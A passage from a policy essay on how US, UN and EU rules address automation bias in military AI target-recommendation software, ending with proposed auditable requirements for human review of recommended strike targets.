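The 2023 wording may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due in early September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the update by late September. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods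 and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations, both within 120 days, but it does not mention automation bias.

#### The 2023 Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed. It says states should train personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. The declaration explicitly includes decision-support systems.

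It is not legally binding and relies mainly on training to deal with automation bias. A state could meet it with a briefing, which only partly worked in Skitka's experiment.

#### The UN talks

Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group's provisional draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This clause doesn't specify any measures or a level of success, so a government could claim to have complied by taking any measure, however small. Compliance is easier to check for other clauses, such as those on realistic testing and on limiting the area, duration and number of attacks.

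The group adopted a weaker final text on 4 September 2026. IANS, relaying a Washington Post report, writes that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed a provision that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack, the requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and references to explainability and traceability. IANS does not list the clause on automation bias among the deletions, which is weak evidence that it survived. The text still describes human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law.

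Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The CCW's review conference did not start negotiations. On 21 November it gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but CCW decisions need consensus.

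Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the conference from a pro-treaty point of view. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

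Even a binding instrument might not cover software that only recommends targets. The September text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with no operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this wording could include parts of a network of sensors and analytical software, because it depends on what the combination can do. On that reading, a recommendation system linked to a launcher might count if changing a setting were enough to remove the human approval. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

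A different UN forum may suit such systems better. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, report that UN discussions now include a forum on military uses of AI in general.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific rules, but they don't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act requires civilian systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the systems provide recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

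The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent and authorised people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The system must log when it was used, which database it searched, what input produced the match and who verified it. An inspector could check all of this from the log. A face match in Europe can therefore be subject to more precise review rules than a target recommended for a missile strike.

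| Instrument | Binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| IHL | Yes | Yes, because the duties apply to an attack whatever information led to it |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | On the US military | Yes if the software is part of a weapon, doubtful for a separate planning system |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN experts' text, September 2026 | No | Apparently not, though the wording leaves room for dispute |
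| EU AI Act | Yes | Not if its use is exclusively military |

### Whether new rules would help

Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommends the same ban and would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Neither limit would directly affect a list of names that a person approves in 20 seconds each. The ban could encourage such lists, since adding an approval step would be the easiest way to take a weapon outside it. Supporters of binding limits therefore have good reason to include recommendation systems, as the House bill on secondary sources would do in the United States. They can also point out that voluntary safeguards are easy to withdraw. The UN clause on reviewing AI-identified targets was dropped in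 the final revisions, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

A treaty limit on the pace of review would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but no foreign government can see whether an analyst spent 15 minutes or 15 seconds on a target. A state that obeyed the limit would accept delay while an enemy might secretly ignore it. A broad limit could also restrict software that warns aircrews about a bus near the target. The verification problem is a strong objection to a treaty limit but a much weaker one to national law, because a legislature can require records and send someone to read them.

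Russia argues that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to JURIST. They have a point about the legal standard. A commander who attacks on a cue without checking it, when a check was feasible, already breaks the law, and a rule written around the software of 2026 could soon be obsolete. But the law can be very hard to enforce, because nobody can judge afterwards what was feasible without knowing what the reviewer saw, how old the information was and how many other targets were waiting. Article 57 does not require anyone to keep those records.

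Other critics doubt that required approval adds any control. Madeleine Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people usually can't provide that oversight, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable. Kahn's warning about a false sense of security is similar.

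The experiments support this criticism only in part, since the West Point cadets, who could study the aircraft, rarely followed wrong AI advice. Approval can add control if the reviewer has something to check, and abolishing it would leave nobody to stop a wrong recommendation. Green himself proposes that agencies be required to show that oversight works before relying on it. For a targeting cell, that means writing the conditions for a real check into the rule and testing whether they are met.

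### Rewriting "a human shall remain in the loop"

A unit could comply with this sentence by having one tired analyst approve a target every few seconds. The requirements below would replace that sentence. Their numbers are illustrative, and a real unit would set its own according to its weapons, its staff and how quickly its targets change.

| Requirement | What an inspector checks | What it would miss |
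|---|---|---|
| Before approving, each reviewer opens the newest image of the target and its surroundings out to 200 metres, and records the people and civilian buildings in it. | Viewing logs, and a random sample of answers compared with the images | People indoors, and activity that the reviewer sees but misinterprets |
| The screen shows when somebody last observed the site. The software blocks approval if that was more than 14 days ago. | Dates in the record compared with the original images | Changes since the last image, and a recent image that the reviewer misreads |
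| Refusing takes no more steps than approving. A refusal stands until somebody attaches new evidence. | Refused targets that staff later approved, and what had changed | Doubts that reviewers kept to themselves, and pressure outside the system |
| No analyst examines more than 22 candidates in a seven-hour shift, including those they reject. | Candidate counts, staff rosters and the number of buildings in each entry | Rushed checks within the limit, and other duties during the shift |
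| Every three months, reviewers face seeded errors in replayed data, including civilians that the software does not flag. | Results for each type of error, and what the unit did about them | Kinds of error that nobody planted, and behaviour on an ordinary day |
| The commander signs a statement of how many recommendations are likely to be wrong and how the unit measured this. | The measurement, its date and the conditions it covered | Whether that many errors can be justified |

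At the limit of 22 candidates, the analyst has 15 minutes for each and is busy for just under 80 per cent of the shift. A unit that reaches the limit every day needs more staff or fewer targets.

Requirements also have to define dates precisely. A clerk who corrects a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old record may give it today's date. The Minab school's entry might have passed a rule based on the last edit, but a rule based on the last observation could have forced somebody to get a new picture. The reviewer would then have had to count the civilian buildings in it.

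Some failures appear only when an inspector compares different records. If an analyst's 22 files were each open for 25 minutes in one seven-hour shift, the viewing times add up to more than nine hours. The analyst must have had several files open at once, so the viewing times overstate how long the analyst spent looking at them.

The number of refusals can also show that human review is failing. Suppose the commander's statement estimates that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the log shows 20 refusals. Even if every refusal was correct, reviewers approved at least 80 wrong recommendations. The inspector can't identify which ones, but can report the failure to the commander. A quota of 100 refusals would not solve the problem, because reviewers could meet it by refusing at random.

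The commander's statement is meant for cases like the order that Israeli officers described to +972. Analysts following such an order could open every image, stay within their limit and still approve people they had reason to think were wrongly marked. Requiring a signature would show who had accepted the error rate and what they knew about it, though it would not prevent these approvals.

Any version of the rule also needs an exception for immediate threats, since a Patriot crew can't take 15 minutes to review an incoming missile. The person who uses the exception should record the threat and the time available, and the unit should report how often the exception is used. If half of a month's targets were recorded as "immediate", the inspector should compare those targets with the planning files. A building that had been on a list for three weeks was probably not an immediate threat, unless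 something had just happened there.

The inspector needs access to classified logs and should report to a superior who is not responsible for the number of strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 leaves accountability for US military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. An inspector general could inspect the logs within that structure, but would need authority to report missing ones to Congress as well as to the commander who failed to keep them.
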